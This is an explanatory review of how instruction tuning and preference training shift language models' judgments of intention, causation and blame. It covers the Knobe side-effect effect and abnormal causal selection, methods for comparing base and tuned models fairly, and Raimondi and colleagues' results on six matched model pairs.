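# How instruction tuning and preference training change language models' judgments of intention, causation and deception

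## What are intentional and causal attributions, and what does post-training do to a model?

A large language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text until it predicts well what comes next, which produces a *base model*. They then train it on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. This second phase is called *post-training*, and it produces a *tuned model*, such as a commercial chatbot.

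Developers post-train models to make them more useful and less harmful. They rarely aim to change how a model judges whether an action was intentional or which of two events caused an accident. But the same network produces all of a model's answers, so training for helpfulness or safety can also change its answers to questions that nobody had in mind. The question here is whether it changes judgments that psychologists have studied in people for decades: who did what on purpose, what caused what, who deserves blame, and who deceived whom.

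An *intentional attribution* is a judgment that someone acted intentionally, or knew or meant something. A *causal attribution* is a judgment that a person or event caused an outcome. Judgments about deception rely heavily on intentional attributions, since whether a false statement deceives or merely misinforms depends on what the speaker knew and meant. Psychologists mostly collect these judgments by asking people questions about *vignettes*, short stories whose versions differ in one or a few details.

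### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked people in a Manhattan park about the following story. A vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants as much profit as he can get. They start the program, and it harms the environment. Of those who read this version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

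Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman is just as indifferent, but this time the environment benefits. In this group, 77% said that he did not help it intentionally, and Knobe later compared the remaining 23% with the 82%. Each of the study's 78 participants read only one version.

The result is odd because the chairman's state of mind looks the same in both stories. He foresees an effect on the environment, doesn't aim at it, and goes ahead for the money. The stories differ only in whether the effect is good or bad. People call a foreseen side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful, a tendency now known as the *side-effect effect*, or the Knobe effect. Knobe found it again with a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill and sends soldiers either into or out of the line of fire. In that experiment,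 77% of participants called the harm intentional, while 30% called the help intentional. Across the two experiments, participants gave the harming agents 4.8 out of 6 points of blame and the helping agents 1.4 points of praise. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise may explain the difference in judgments of intention.

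The effect has generally held up well. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) tested a German version of the story on 2,295 people randomly sampled from Germany's population. They found that 90.5% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 7.5% said he helped it intentionally, a wider gap than in nearly all earlier studies. The gap was about 20 percentage points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among natives, but this finding was exploratory and needs replication. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students who read sixteen different stories. Twenty-six readers per story is too few to judge any single story, but the absence of the effect across the whole set suggests that it depends on the story or the population more than the fame of the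 chairman story would imply.

Researchers dispute whether people who answer this way are making a mistake, and what they are responding to. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, reviews a rival to Knobe's explanation. On this account, we expect people to prevent harm and welcome benefits, so indifference reveals something about a person's attitude when the effect is harmful but not when it is beneficial. When experimenters evened out the attitudes by making the harming chairman more reluctant and the helping one more welcoming, readers judged the two actions equally intentional. When experimenters offered other ways of describing what the chairman did, readers rarely chose "intentionally" and instead said, in both stories, that he *knowingly* brought the effect about. This last result matters for testing language models, because a model that answers "knowingly,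 but not intentionally" may be departing from human answers to the yes-or-no question while agreeing with what people say when they have more options.

### Billy, Suzy and the broken horse

Causal attributions are puzzling too. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a vignette about a merry-go-round horse that can bear the weight of only one child. Suzy is already sitting on it. Billy is not allowed on, but he climbs up anyway, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused the horse to break, even though it took both children's weight to break it and Billy could have sat there safely if Suzy had been elsewhere.

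When an outcome depends on several events, people tend to name the unusual or rule-breaking one as the cause, a tendency called *abnormal selection*. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021) found that people do this even when the outcome has not happened yet. The clearest evidence that the rule itself matters comes from changing only the rule. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) discusses a story in which an administrative assistant and a professor take the last two pens from an office. People tend to say that the professor caused the shortage if only assistants may take pens, but they are much less inclined to say so if both may take them.

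Why would a rule about who may take pens bear on what caused the pens to run out? One answer, the necessity/sufficiency model of Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, is that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and that they more readily imagine things going as they ought to. Take an outcome that needed two events, F and A, and ask how strongly F counts as a cause. Sometimes a person imagines F not happening. Then the outcome vanishes, and F passes the test of necessity. At other times the person imagines F happening and checks whether that suffices for the outcome, which it does only if A happens too. Averaged over many such checks, the causal strength of F comes to

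P(F = 0) + P(F = 1) × P(A = 1),

where each P is the probability of *imagining* that the event happens (1) or does not happen (0).

Suppose, for illustration, that people imagine a permitted act happening 80% of the time and a forbidden act 20% of the time. Billy's climb then scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, while Suzy's sitting on the horse scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If both children had been allowed on, each would have scored 0.84, so Billy's disobedience raises his own score by 0.12 and lowers Suzy's by 0.48. The model also predicts that breaking a rule should add more to a person's causal score when the other person is breaking one too (here from 0.36 to 0.84, against 0.84 to 0.96). Gill and colleagues tested this on 1,000 people with stories about moral rules and on 3,000 with stories about how organs and machine parts should work, and found the predicted pattern in both.

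The norm need not be moral, as the second experiment implies. Nie and colleagues distinguish *prescriptive* norms, about what is supposed to happen, from *statistical* norms, about what usually happens, and an event can be abnormal by either standard. Abnormal selection also seems to be more than an indirect way of blaming someone. *Expectations affect physical causation judgments* (Gerstenberg and Icard, 2020) found the same pattern when people watched animations of physical interactions, where there was nobody to blame.

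### How cause, intention and blame feed one another

In a common account, blame is the last in a series of judgments (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012). When something bad happens, the observer first asks whether a person caused it and, if so, whether they did it intentionally. If it was intentional, the observer considers the person's reasons and blames them much less if those reasons justify the act. If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the person should have prevented the outcome and whether they could have.

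Blame also differs from wrongness. Guglielmo describes an experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether it did. Judgments of how wrong her action was depended on her desires and beliefs, and hardly on the outcome. Judgments of blame also depended on the outcome. Asking a model whether an act was wrong therefore can't replace asking it who is to blame.

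The chairman story suggests that the badness of an outcome also affects whether people judge it intentional, and other findings suggest a similar effect on judgments of cause. In one study in Guglielmo's review, people held a driver more causally responsible for a crash when he was hurrying to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide a gift. The psychologist Mark Alicke takes such results to show that people exaggerate the driver's causal role because they want to blame him. Guglielmo thinks it more likely that they treat the cocaine as evidence of recklessness, which would be a sensible inference. Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that people revise their judgments of blame and cause in light of each other.

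This means that training can change a language model's causal attributions even if it doesn't involve the word "cause". Suppose post-training makes a model more likely to condemn the chairman. Only experiments can show how this affects its intentional attributions. They may rise too, if the text the model learned from associates condemnation with intention. Or post-training may weaken that association, so that the model condemns the chairman as strongly as people do but still denies that he harmed the environment intentionally.

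Often there is no single human answer for a model to match. Nie and colleagues gathered 144 causal stories from the research literature and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. On 46 of them, nearly a third, between 40% and 60% of people said yes. Of their 62 stories about whether an act was morally permissible, 29 split people in this way. Some of the disagreement about causes may come from disagreement about morals. Gill and colleagues cite evidence that people who think abortion is wrong are more likely to name a doctor who performs one as the cause of a further outcome. So a model can fail to match people either by giving an answer that most of them reject or by giving a single answer where they are divided.

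### What each kind of training rewards

Developers train a base model by *next-token prediction*. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true or kind. If a base model is given the chairman story and a question, its probabilities for "yes" and "no" will reflect how similar passages tend to continue.

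*Instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning, keeps that objective but changes the training text. Developers collect example requests, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to reproduce the answers, which rewards it for answering as the writers of the examples did. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta used 27,540 such examples for its Llama 2 Chat model.

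*Preference training* requires only that somebody can tell a better answer from a worse one. Raters typically see two answers to the same request and pick one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts how much raters would approve of it. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for changing the language model too much from its starting point.

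*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) has the same objective as RLHF but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the answer that raters chose relative to the one they rejected, while again keeping the model close to the starting model.

*Constitutional training* replaces some of the raters' choices with written principles. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. According to Almeida and colleagues, Anthropic had Claude 2.1 criticise and revise its own answers using a list of principles, then used the results for further training. A model can also supply the preferences itself by comparing pairs of answers against the principles. Both methods reward answers that conform to the principles as a model applies them.

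Developers commonly combine these methods. Claude 2.1's training used both RLHF and Constitutional AI, while Google's Gemini Pro went through supervised fine-tuning on data partly inspired by Constitutional AI, followed by RLHF. A base model and the tuned model made from it form a *matched pair*. If the two answer the chairman story differently, the difference shows the combined effect of the tuning but not which method caused it.

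### Should training on human feedback make a model more human?

Almeida and colleagues say that RLHF should not, in principle, move models away from ordinary human responses and should presumably make them more human-like. This expectation is partly reasonable. The feedback comes from humans, and instruction tuning at least gets a model to answer the question about the chairman, where a base model might continue the story.

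In preference training, a rater compares two answers and says which is better, which is a different task from answering the question. Someone stopped in a park might immediately say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Shown a bare "yes" next to a careful paragraph that distinguishes foreseeing a harm from aiming at it, the same person may reasonably prefer the paragraph. A model trained on that preference learns to write the paragraph, and the training data doesn't record that the rater would have answered "yes".

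Nie and colleagues infer that preference training will make models differ from how people actually act, because people often act in their own interest but want others to be altruistic. Studies of self-driving cars have found a stark contrast of this kind. Nie and colleagues' argument is about what a person does in a dilemma, and it is less clear that it applies to judging whether Billy broke the horse, where the rater has no interest at stake. In both cases, though, giving an answer is different from approving of one.

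Training a model to maximize raters' scores can also hide disagreement among them. Suppose 60 people in 100 would say "yes" to a vignette, 40 would say "no", and each prefers the answer they would give. A model that learns to predict their answers does best by putting 60% of its probability on "yes", while a model that learns to get the highest score does best, if nothing constrains it, by always answering "yes". The minority's answer then disappears even though every rater was candid. Real raters are also not a random sample of the public, and the people who write a list of principles are an even smaller group.

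A base model learns from what people wrote, which is not the same as what they would say if asked. Post-training might correct some of that mismatch and add some of its own, so none of this shows that it moves models' judgments further from people's.

Post-training may change a model's judgments in three ways. They may become more *normative*, meaning closer to how people should judge by some standard, whereas *descriptive* judgments match how people do judge. They may become more *hedged*, meaning that the model says one can't tell, chooses the midpoint of a scale, qualifies its answer, or refuses to give one. Or they may become less *representative*, meaning that the model's *response distribution* (the share of its probability that goes to each possible answer) no longer resembles the spread of answers among people. The three can occur together. Suppose a tuned model is asked whether Billy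 caused the horse to break, and on every run it replies that both children contributed and that one can't single out either. The model is hedging, it is arguably applying a stricter standard for causes than people do, and its answers don't represent the people who would simply say yes.

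## How can a base model and a tuned model be compared fairly?

To tell whether post-training has made a model's judgments more normative, more hedged or less representative, we have to compare its answers with those it would have given without post-training. This requires two models that differ only in their post-training, and a way of asking questions that works equally well on both. Suitable pairs of models are easy to find, but a suitable way of asking is harder to find because post-training teaches models to answer the question they are asked.

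### Four kinds of comparison

The cleanest design uses matched pairs, each made up of a base model and the tuned model built from it. If the experimenter questions both in the same way, any difference in their answers must come from post-training. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) uses matched pairs to study the side-effect effect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses 120 pairs to predict people's decisions in games. The design shows only the combined effect of post-training, and it cannot be used for commercial chatbots whose developers keep the base model private.

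A developer may also release the same model at several stages, such as after instruction tuning and again after preference training. Comparing successive stages can show which kind of training changed an answer. However, this comparison shows only how preference training affects a model that has already been instruction-tuned, and its effect on a base model may differ.

Studies of commercial models often compare successive versions, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which may differ in size, training text and post-training all at once. Two older OpenAI models come closer to isolating one stage of post-training. According to Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, text-davinci-002 had supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 had reinforcement learning as well. But outsiders can't check whether anything else changed between them.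 A model can even change while keeping its name. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that GPT-4 in March may differ substantially from GPT-4 in September.

Many studies compare tuned models with people, which shows how far a chatbot's judgments differ from human ones but not why. If a chatbot denies that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, its base model might have denied it too. To isolate the effect of post-training, a study has to compare a base model with the tuned model made from it, or compare successive training stages of the same model.

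### Getting an answer out of a model

The most natural method is to let the model write its answer. Software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so a model that puts 60% of its probability on "yes" will say "yes" every time. At temperature 1 it will say "yes" on about 60% of runs, so repeated sampling estimates the response distribution. Researchers then have to sort the responses by the answer they give. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, labelled 2,070 responses by hand to train and test a classifier that does this. It sorted 99% of the test responses correctly, compared with 55% for simple string matching. No classifier can extract an answer if a tuned model refuses to give one or a base model continues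 the story instead.

Raimondi and colleagues asked models to rate how intentional an action was, from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional). In one of their stories, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline although he knows it will kill babies. Numeric ratings are easy to average, but a mean of 5 can come from a model that always outputs 5 or from one that outputs 0 half the time and 10 the other half.

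Where experimenters have access to the model's probabilities, they needn't generate any text. They end the prompt where the answer should come, read the probability of each permitted answer, and *normalise*, which means rescaling these probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model's share of "yes" is then

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Dividing the probability of each permitted answer by their total gives the distribution over those answers without sampling noise. The result is misleading when the model puts little probability on any of them. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "no" has 0.01. The formula gives 75% "yes", although the model would almost always have written something else. Shapira and colleagues therefore excluded any pair in which either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers. The problem is acute for base models. When the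 experimenters replaced the structured ending of their prompt with looser wording, the total probability of the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

A tuned model's first token may not contain its answer, because tuned models often open with "Sure" or decline to answer. Wang and colleagues gave six tuned models 414 opinion questions and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written answer. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals explained some of the mismatches, but many had other causes. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that tuned models' written answers are more robust than their first-token probabilities to changes in how a question is presented.

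Tuned models can also put nearly all their probability on one way of beginning a response. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 gave its top first token an average probability of 0.995 when solving maths problems. Yet forcing it to start with a much less probable token hardly changed how often it solved the problem. This doesn't transfer directly to "yes" or "no" questions, where the first token is the answer, but it is a reason not to treat a 99% probability on a first token as 99% confidence in a judgment.

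### Formats that favour one model

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. An experimenter can put a vignette inside these markers, using a *chat template*, or present it as plain text. If each model gets its usual format, a difference in their answers could come from the format or the training, but using the same format for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. It is best to try both approaches, as Shapira and colleagues did.

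The order and labels of the answers also affect which one a model chooses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and found a substantial bias related to the label "A" in all of them. The smaller models strongly favoured that label, and the bias was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. Lin describes a case in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models' moral preferences. The usual precaution is to shuffle the answers. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, asked about white lies and other indirect uses of language, presenting the answers to each question in five random orders.

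A base model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples placed before the question. Raimondi and colleagues' prompt contains none, which probably handicaps the base models. But examples can bias the answers to questions of opinion, because each example has to contain an answer and the model may copy it. Wang and colleagues showed the largest Llama 2 chat model a dummy example that ended in "C". The model then gave "C" the highest probability on about 85% of the questions, compared with 32% when they gave it a strict instruction and no example.

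A model that reproduces the side-effect effect on the chairman story may be repeating the literature. Philosophers and psychologists have discussed the story in print since 2003, so the training text of most language models very likely includes it, along with the percentages of people who gave each answer. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that anyone who wants to use model answers in place of human ones must first show that the prompts have not leaked into the training data. Leakage is less of a problem for matched pairs of base and tuned models, since both learned from the same initial text, but post-training may make it easier for a question to bring out what the base model had memorised. The obvious safeguard is to use new stories. Hu and Levy took a similar precaution in their work on word prediction, adding sentences from news articles published after the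 models' training data ended.

### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

Hu and Levy used six models to test how much results depend on whether one asks a model a question or measures its probabilities directly. For example, to find out whether a model has learned that archers release arrows, one can give it "The archer released the" and compare the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview", or one can ask it which of the two words is more likely to come next. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results in tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. The two methods agreed less as the questions became less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. They used only three kinds of prompt and no worked examples, so better prompting might narrow the gap.

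*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) reports the more relevant experiment, which used base and tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT. The researchers counted how often each model favoured the more plausible sentence in pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Mistral's scores on pairs of this kind were as follows:

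| Method | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | 82% | 73% |
| Ask which sentence is more plausible | 63% | 84% |
| Ask for a plausibility rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% |
| Ask of each sentence whether it is plausible | 14% | 46% |

Guessing would score 25% in the last row and 50% in the others. Tuning improved Mistral's judgments of plausibility when the model was asked directly, but made them somewhat worse when they were measured by the probabilities it assigned to sentences. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance on any of the prompts, although their sentence probabilities showed that they had learned a good deal about plausibility. Tuning had little effect on their scores by that measure. On the same sentences, Falcon's score fell from 79% to 74% and MPT's stayed at 71%.

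With vignettes, experimenters can't easily measure probabilities instead of asking questions. They could compare the probability of "The chairman harmed the environment intentionally" with that of the same sentence ending in "unintentionally". But Kauf and colleagues point out that such probabilities also depend on how common and how long the words are, and that people tend to write down what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. A sentence that most people would agree with can therefore be improbable as text.

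Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compare testing language models to testing young children, who may fail a task because they don't understand the question. In their experiments, more demanding formats lowered models' scores, especially for small models and those with little training. They didn't study post-training, but if it makes questions easier to follow, as Mistral's scores suggest, it can bring out a tendency the base model already had, which an experimenter may mistake for a new one.

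### When a base model ignores the question

The three main base models that Raimondi and colleagues tested gave average ratings between 3.55 and 5.59 out of 10, and rated harmful side effects at most half a point higher than helpful ones. A model whose ratings did not depend on the story would produce much the same results, so these ratings can't show on their own that base models judge the two cases neutrally.

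The base models' middling averages probably came from ratings spread across the scale rather than from repeated answers of 5. A rough calculation from the published figures supports this. Each run's average covers 40 stories, and the base models' averages varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the ratings within a run were independent, ratings of a single story typically had a standard deviation of about 0.6 × √40 ≈ 3.8 points. Picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would give 3.2.

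Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found something similar with multiple-choice questions. Americans divide almost evenly when a survey asks their sex, while most say "no" when it asks whether they gave birth in the past year. After the researchers averaged over all orders of the answers, base models split almost evenly on these and all the other questions. This can happen if a model always picks "A", because it then says "yes" when "yes" comes first and "no" when "no" does. Averaging cancels that bias and leaves a 50/50 split that doesn't reflect any judgment about the question. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but they weren't consistently closer to the census.

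A model may give middling answers about intention because it is undecided or because it is not following the story. An experimenter can tell which by adding questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the chairman knew about the harm. A model that follows the story will get these right even if it is undecided about intention. If a base model gives middling answers to these too, its answers about intention are not evidence of how it judges.

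### Measuring the distance from people

Suppose 70% of people say a character acted intentionally and 30% say she didn't. Model A puts 60% of its probability on "yes" and 40% on "no". Model B puts 99% on "yes" and 1% on "no".

*Majority agreement* only checks whether the model's more probable answer is also the majority's, so both models pass. The *absolute error* is the distance between the model's share of "yes" and people's share, which is 0.10 for A and 0.29 for B. Its average over many stories is the *mean absolute error*. *Total variation distance* also works for questions with more than two answers. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and people's share for each answer, which equals the absolute error when there are only two answers.

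*Cross-entropy* takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each answer, weights it by the share of people who chose that answer, and reverses the sign of the total:

- Model A: −(0.7 × ln 0.60 + 0.3 × ln 0.40) ≈ 0.63
- Model B: −(0.7 × ln 0.99 + 0.3 × ln 0.01) ≈ 1.39

The lowest possible cross-entropy here is 0.61, which a model gets by assigning the two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. A scores 0.02 above this minimum and B scores 0.78 above it. B's score is so high because it gave a probability of 1% to an answer that 30% of people chose.

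A model that ignores every story and always answers 50/50 has an absolute error of 0.20 and a cross-entropy of 0.69, so it beats B on both. A base model can therefore look more human than its tuned version because it doesn't follow the question. *Correlation* avoids this problem because it measures how closely the model's share of "yes" rises and falls with people's from one story to the next, so a model that never varies gets no credit. But correlation doesn't measure how far apart the shares are. If people say "yes" 90%, 70% and 50% of the time to three stories, and a model says it 59%, 57% and 55% of the time, the correlation is perfect even though the model is 31 points off on the first story.

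Small choices in the definitions can reverse a ranking. Nie and colleagues count a response as "ambiguous" when the share of "yes" is within 10 percentage points of 50%, and check whether the model and people fall into the same category. By that rule, A, at exactly 60%, is ambiguous and disagrees with people, while B agrees with them. Cross-entropy computed against only the majority's answer also favours B, which scores 0.01 compared with 0.51 for A (lower is better).

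### Hundreds of samples are not hundreds of participants

Raimondi and colleagues sampled each model 283 times per story because an earlier human study had 283 participants. They write that the samples are "not intended to simulate 283 independent agents", but their main statistical test treats the samples as observations, much as if they were people tested under several conditions.

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many samples make it ten times smaller. This is reasonable when the observations are people, because each new participant adds information about the population. Another sample from a model only adds information about how that model responds to that prompt. With enough samples, almost any difference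 becomes statistically significant. In Raimondi and colleagues' appendix, two small base models have side-effect gaps of −0.05 and −0.09 on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference of 0.04 points is far too small to matter, but its p-value is .009.

In Lin's example, treating 1,000 completions as 1,000 participants makes confidence intervals far too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends counting independent units, such as distinct prompts, when planning a study's size. The risk appears to be real, since *Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that psychology experiments run on models produce more falsely significant findings than those run on people.

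More samples can't correct a model whose answers differ from people's. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example where the human average is 0.4 and the model's is 0.6. By about 18 simulated answers, the confidence interval is too narrow to include the human average, and further answers only tighten it around the wrong value. They use questions with known human answers to find how many simulated answers one can draw before the intervals miss the human average too often. For yes-or-no questions, they interpret this number as the number of people the model is worth.

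For measuring the effects of post-training, the number of stories and matched pairs of base and tuned models matters more than the number of samples from each model. If tuning were equally likely to strengthen or weaken the side-effect effect, three independent pairs would all move in the predicted direction one time in eight, regardless of how many ratings were drawn from each model.

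## Do tuned models see more intention behind harmful side effects?

In all six matched pairs of base and tuned models that Raimondi and colleagues tested, tuning widened the gap between how intentional the model rated harmful and helpful side effects. The gap was small in the base models but clear in the tuned ones, and in one tuned model it was about twice as large as in people. It is harder to say how tuning changed the models' judgments, because it also raised most models' ratings of helpful side effects and some base models may not have been answering the question.

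### Six models before and after tuning

The pairs come from Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma models and the French company Mistral. They range from about 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Raimondi and colleagues took their stories from *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (Ngo, Kelly and colleagues, 2015), a study of why people show the side-effect effect. Each of the 40 stories has a harmful and a helpful version, making 80 scenarios. In each scenario, somebody knows that an action will have a side effect and doesn't care about it.

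Each model rated every scenario 283 times on the scale from 0 to 10, at temperatures that varied randomly between 0.85 and 1.15. The gap is the average rating for the harmful scenarios minus the average rating for the helpful ones.

| Model | Base: harm | Base: help | Base: gap | Tuned: harm | Tuned: help | Tuned: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
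| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

For comparison, Raimondi and colleagues cite an experiment by Zucchelli and colleagues, in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 scenarios on the same scale. They gave harmful side effects an average of 7.62 and helpful ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15.

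Tuning raised the harm ratings in all six pairs, by 2.6 to 5.2 points, and the help ratings in five of them, by 1.0 to 2.8 points. So most of these models became more likely to call any foreseen side effect intentional, and the change was larger when the side effect was harmful. Mistral's ratings rose by an average of 3.6 points across both kinds of scenario, more than the 1.6-point growth in the gap between its harm and help ratings. An experimenter who had used only harmful scenarios might have attributed Mistral's whole increase to the harm.

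Gemma-2-27B is the exception. Its help ratings fell by 0.7 points, which is why its gap is so much larger than Gemma-2-9B's. The two tuned Gemma models gave harmful side effects nearly the same rating, close to the top of the scale. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size. It does in the Gemma family, but in the Llama family the 1-billion-parameter model has a slightly larger gap than the 8-billion-parameter model.

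Tuning brought some models closer to people but not others, as measured by the mean distance between a model's two averages and the two human averages. This distance fell from 2.4 points to 0.2 for Gemma-2-2B, from 2.4 to 0.7 for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 2.5 to 1.2 for Mistral. It hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B (1.5 to 1.3) or Gemma-2-27B (1.4 to 1.5), and it rose from 1.5 to 2.0 for Gemma-2-9B. With tuning, the two larger Gemma models went from rating harmful side effects well below people's average to rating them well above it. Their base versions do fairly well on this measure partly because people's average for helpful side effects is near the middle of the scale, where random ratings would also average out.

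The human gap is uncertain because it comes from only 22 people. Ngo and colleagues had 283 participants, but those participants rated wordier versions of only 15 of the 40 stories, on a scale from 1 to 8. Their harm ratings were about 1.4 points higher than their help ratings, which is equivalent to about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The tuned Llama and Mistral models have slightly smaller gaps than that, and all three tuned Gemma models have larger ones.

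Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral show a smaller gap than people do between harmful and helpful side effects, because they see more intention behind the helpful ones. Both rated helpful side effects about 2 points higher than Zucchelli's participants did, and harmful ones only slightly higher. A theory from Ngo and colleagues may explain this pattern. They argue that two separate processes produce the side-effect effect in people. For harmful side effects, people who reacted more emotionally gave higher ratings of intention. For helpful ones, emotion made no difference, and people gave lower ratings when they thought few others would act as the person in the story did. If this is right, a model could learn to see harm as intentional without learning to deny that help is intentional. The evidence for the two processes is suggestive at best, since it comes mainly from 16 people in a brain scanner.

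Ngo and colleagues also tried a neutral story, in which a chairman's plan to increase revenue turns a product yellow and he doesn't care about its colour. People rated the colour change as more intentional than helping the environment, although they reported much less emotion about it. Raimondi and colleagues' 80 scenarios include no neutral stories, which would show how much of the general rise in ratings has to do with morality. If a tuned model also rates the colour change as more intentional than its base model does, tuning has partly changed how the model uses the scale.

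### Did the base models follow the question?

Flat ratings may only mean that a base model's answers did not depend on the story. The three base models with the flattest ratings are Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and all six of their averages lie between 3.55 and 3.68. Three companies trained these models separately, so the models are unlikely to have all reached the same middling judgment of intention for both deadly and welcome side effects. A shared tendency to produce some digits more often than others would explain the numbers more easily. For these three models, the comparison therefore shows that tuning produced an asymmetry in the answers, but not that the base models lacked one in their judgments.

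The other three base models did respond to the stories, if only slightly. Take Gemma-2-9B, whose gap was 0.51. Judging by the published standard deviations, the gap in a single run would typically vary by about 0.9 points, so the average over 283 runs should be accurate to within about 0.05 points either way. A gap ten times that size is not sampling noise. The same calculation makes the gaps of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B more than four times as large as their margins of error. (These margins concern only how each model rates these particular scenarios, not how it would rate new ones.)

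A model can show a small average gap because it has a strong tendency but rarely expresses it. Suppose the base version of Gemma-2-9B had the same tendency as the tuned version, but expressed it on only 13% of runs and otherwise picked a number without regard to the story. Its gap would then be 0.13 × 3.83 ≈ 0.50, almost exactly what Raimondi and colleagues measured. In that case, tuning taught the model to answer the question but didn't change how it judges people like the chairman. Alternatively, the base model may have followed the story on every run and been only mildly sensitive to harm. The averages fit both explanations, but the base models' ratings are spread at least as widely as random picking would produce, which favours the first.

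Control questions with obvious answers would distinguish between the two accounts. If the base model correctly rated whether Bill knew that his gadget would kill babies, but still rated harm and help as equally intentional, Raimondi and colleagues' interpretation would be much stronger.

Research on models' internal activity gives another reason to doubt that base models are indifferent to moral content. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched seven matched pairs, including Llama-3.1-8B, for directions in this activity that correspond to five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find the direction for care, for example, they averaged the activity produced by stories about care and subtracted the average for other stories. They then tested whether each direction picked out Reddit posts that human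 readers had labelled as being about the same concern. In every base model, all five directions did better than chance, though sometimes only modestly.

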